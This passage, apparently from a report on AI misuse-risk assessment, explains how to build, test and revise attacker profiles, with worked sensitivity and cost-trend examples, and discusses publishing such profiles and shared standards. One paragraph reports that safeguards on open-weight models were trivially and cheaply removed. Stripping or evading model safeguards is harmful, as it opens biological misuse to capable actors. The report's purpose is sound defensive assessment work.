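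All three reports predate the standard, so these figures are a starting point and don't measure compliance. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports of their time, and some companies had published nothing worth comparing.

Their review includes an example of how a test setting can hide a change. On a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which models had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, a difference that the easier format had not shown.

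### Changing one resource at a time

Even a well-documented attacker profile contains guesses. An assessor can find out which ones affect the conclusion by changing one at a time while keeping the others fixed.

Suppose the locomotive beginner has a 20% chance of making usable parts from a set of castings without the AI model, and a 35% chance with it. Each try at the valve timing has a 10% chance of working without the model and a 20% chance with it. Access to a lathe would raise the chances for the castings to 50% without the model and 60% with it. All tries are independent, and the assessor will worry if the model adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of a running engine.

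| Profile | Without the model | With the model | Gain in points | Over the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: one set of castings, four tries at the timing, no lathe | 7% | 21% | 14 | No |
| Two sets of castings | 12% | 34% | 22 | Yes |
| Three sets of castings | 17% | 43% | 26 | Yes |
| Eight tries at the timing | 11% | 29% | 18 | No |
| Sixteen tries at the timing | 16% | 34% | 18 | No |
| Access to a lathe | 17% | 35% | 18 | No |

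The conclusion changes if beginners can afford two sets of castings instead of one, so the assessor should find out whether they can spare another $400. Patience matters much less, so a rough guess about it is good enough here. As the number of tries at the timing rises, the gain peaks at about 18 points and then falls towards 15, because beginners with enough weekends get the timing right without help.

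Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Neither a lathe nor eight tries at the timing crosses the threshold alone, but together they give a gain of about 21 points. When several changes each come close to the threshold, the assessor should also test them in pairs.

Varying a resource is easiest in automated tests such as *ABC-Bench*, because nobody has to recruit participants for each new setting. AISI, for example, has plotted success against token budget. Trials with people are much harder to repeat. If Hong and colleagues had divided their 153 participants among three levels of equipment, with and without AI, each group would have had about 25 people and, at the success rates they observed, one or two successes. It makes more sense to do the calculation first and run trials only for the one or two resources that could change the answer.

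### Why dollar figures age

If a profile gives an attacker $1,000 to run a model, the attacker it describes becomes stronger each time the price of a run falls. At $10 a run, the budget buys 100 runs. The next table assumes that the price halves every year (an invented rate) and that the model succeeds in one run in 1,000.

| Years after the profile was written | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
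|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 18% |
| 2 | 400 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 55% |

Neither the profile nor the model has changed, but the attacker is now more likely than not to succeed.

Token prices are a poor guide to how much an attacker saves, because newer models may use more tokens on the same task. Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, but the task takes 12 million tokens instead of 2 million. Tokens are 90% cheaper, but the cost of the task falls only 40%, from $20 to $12. The saving also depends on how often the model succeeds, so cost per completed task is the better measure to track.

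That cost may fall in sudden steps as cheaper models come out, and the trend then depends heavily on the dates an assessor picks. For example, if completing a task costs $40 in January, $10 that July and $8 the following July, the cost falls by 75% in the first six months but by only 20% over the next year.

| Period | Fall in cost, as a yearly rate | Projected cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 16-fold | $0.50 |
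| All 18 months | 2.9-fold | $2.74 |
| Last 12 months | 1.25-fold | $6.40 |

An attacker with $1,000 next year could complete 2,000 tasks under the first projection and about 156 under the last. An assessor would do better to check the current price at each assessment than to rely on either projection.

Laboratory costs won't follow the price of computing. At 3% inflation, a group would need about $17,400 to buy what $15,000 bought five years earlier, so a fixed equipment budget gradually describes a weaker attacker. A profile should therefore give separate budgets for computing and physical goods, date both and record what each would buy at the time.

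### What should prompt a revision

The sensitivity table also shows when a profile needs revising. If a second set of castings would change the conclusion, the assessor should review the profile when castings get cheaper, but a drop in the price of lathes is less urgent. For biological and cyber misuse, several resource assumptions have already become harder to leave unchanged.

Model access is probably the most urgent assumption to update. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biology, reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found them comparable to the best models available. Removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap, and she thinks many capable actors could do it. Limiting an attacker profile to a hosted model with working filters now needs a justification. But Guerra stresses that getting information is one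 small step towards an attack, so easier model access doesn't justify assuming that the attacker has more equipment.

The staffing assumption may be the next to need updating. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biology tools across a whole project. If they can do this reliably, an attacker might no longer need a separate specialist for each tool. The brief calls its assessment preliminary, so for now it is a reason to rerun the test with a smaller team.

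A test can become outdated while the attacker profile behind it is still current. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how well each question separates stronger models from weaker ones. It finds that many questions no longer do, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. A threshold based on the outdated questions would flag every new model, whatever attacker the assessor had assumed.

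Revisions can also make the assumed attacker weaker. In a strategy published in August, RAND (2026) recommends more screening of customers and products that could contribute to a biological weapon. If suppliers widely adopted such screening, assessors could reasonably assume that fewer attackers can get restricted materials.

### Could a published profile help attackers?

Attackers already know how much money and time they have, so they learn little from most lines of a profile. The reasoning behind the profile is more sensitive, because explaining which step stops most attackers, and what kind of help would get them past it, shows them where to spend their money. Publishing a low budget could also encourage people who had assumed they couldn't afford an attack, and Righetti's estimates suggest that extra attempts could add a lot to the risk.

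McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, share them with an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. This protects the details, but readers have to trust a check they can't repeat. For resource assumptions, a developer could often avoid this problem by publishing the seven lines, with a range instead of an exact budget, and sharing the analysis of bottlenecks privately.

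### Would a shared standard spread the same mistake?

Suppose five assessors each have a 30% chance of choosing a profile that misses a dangerous attacker. All five will miss the attacker about 0.2% of the time if they choose independently, and 30% of the time if they all copy one profile. Real assessors read the same few studies and often borrow RAND's tiers, so their choices aren't independent. Sharing a profile would therefore raise the chance that they all miss the attacker by less than this example suggests, though the increase could still be large.

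The objection is strongest against a standard that fixes the amounts. If a standard fixed only the headings, one developer could assume $15,000 and another $500,000, and readers could see the difference. Assessors could also run one common profile to make results comparable, plus at least one of their own. A single profile would be too narrow. RAND argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, whereas higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught are more likely to deter a well-funded group or a state. An assessment based on only one of these types of attacker could lead a developer to invest in the wrong safeguard.

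Shared headings can also spread omissions. STREAM requires developers to state the type of actor but not the actor's budget, time or equipment, so every developer could comply in full and leave out the same three assumptions.
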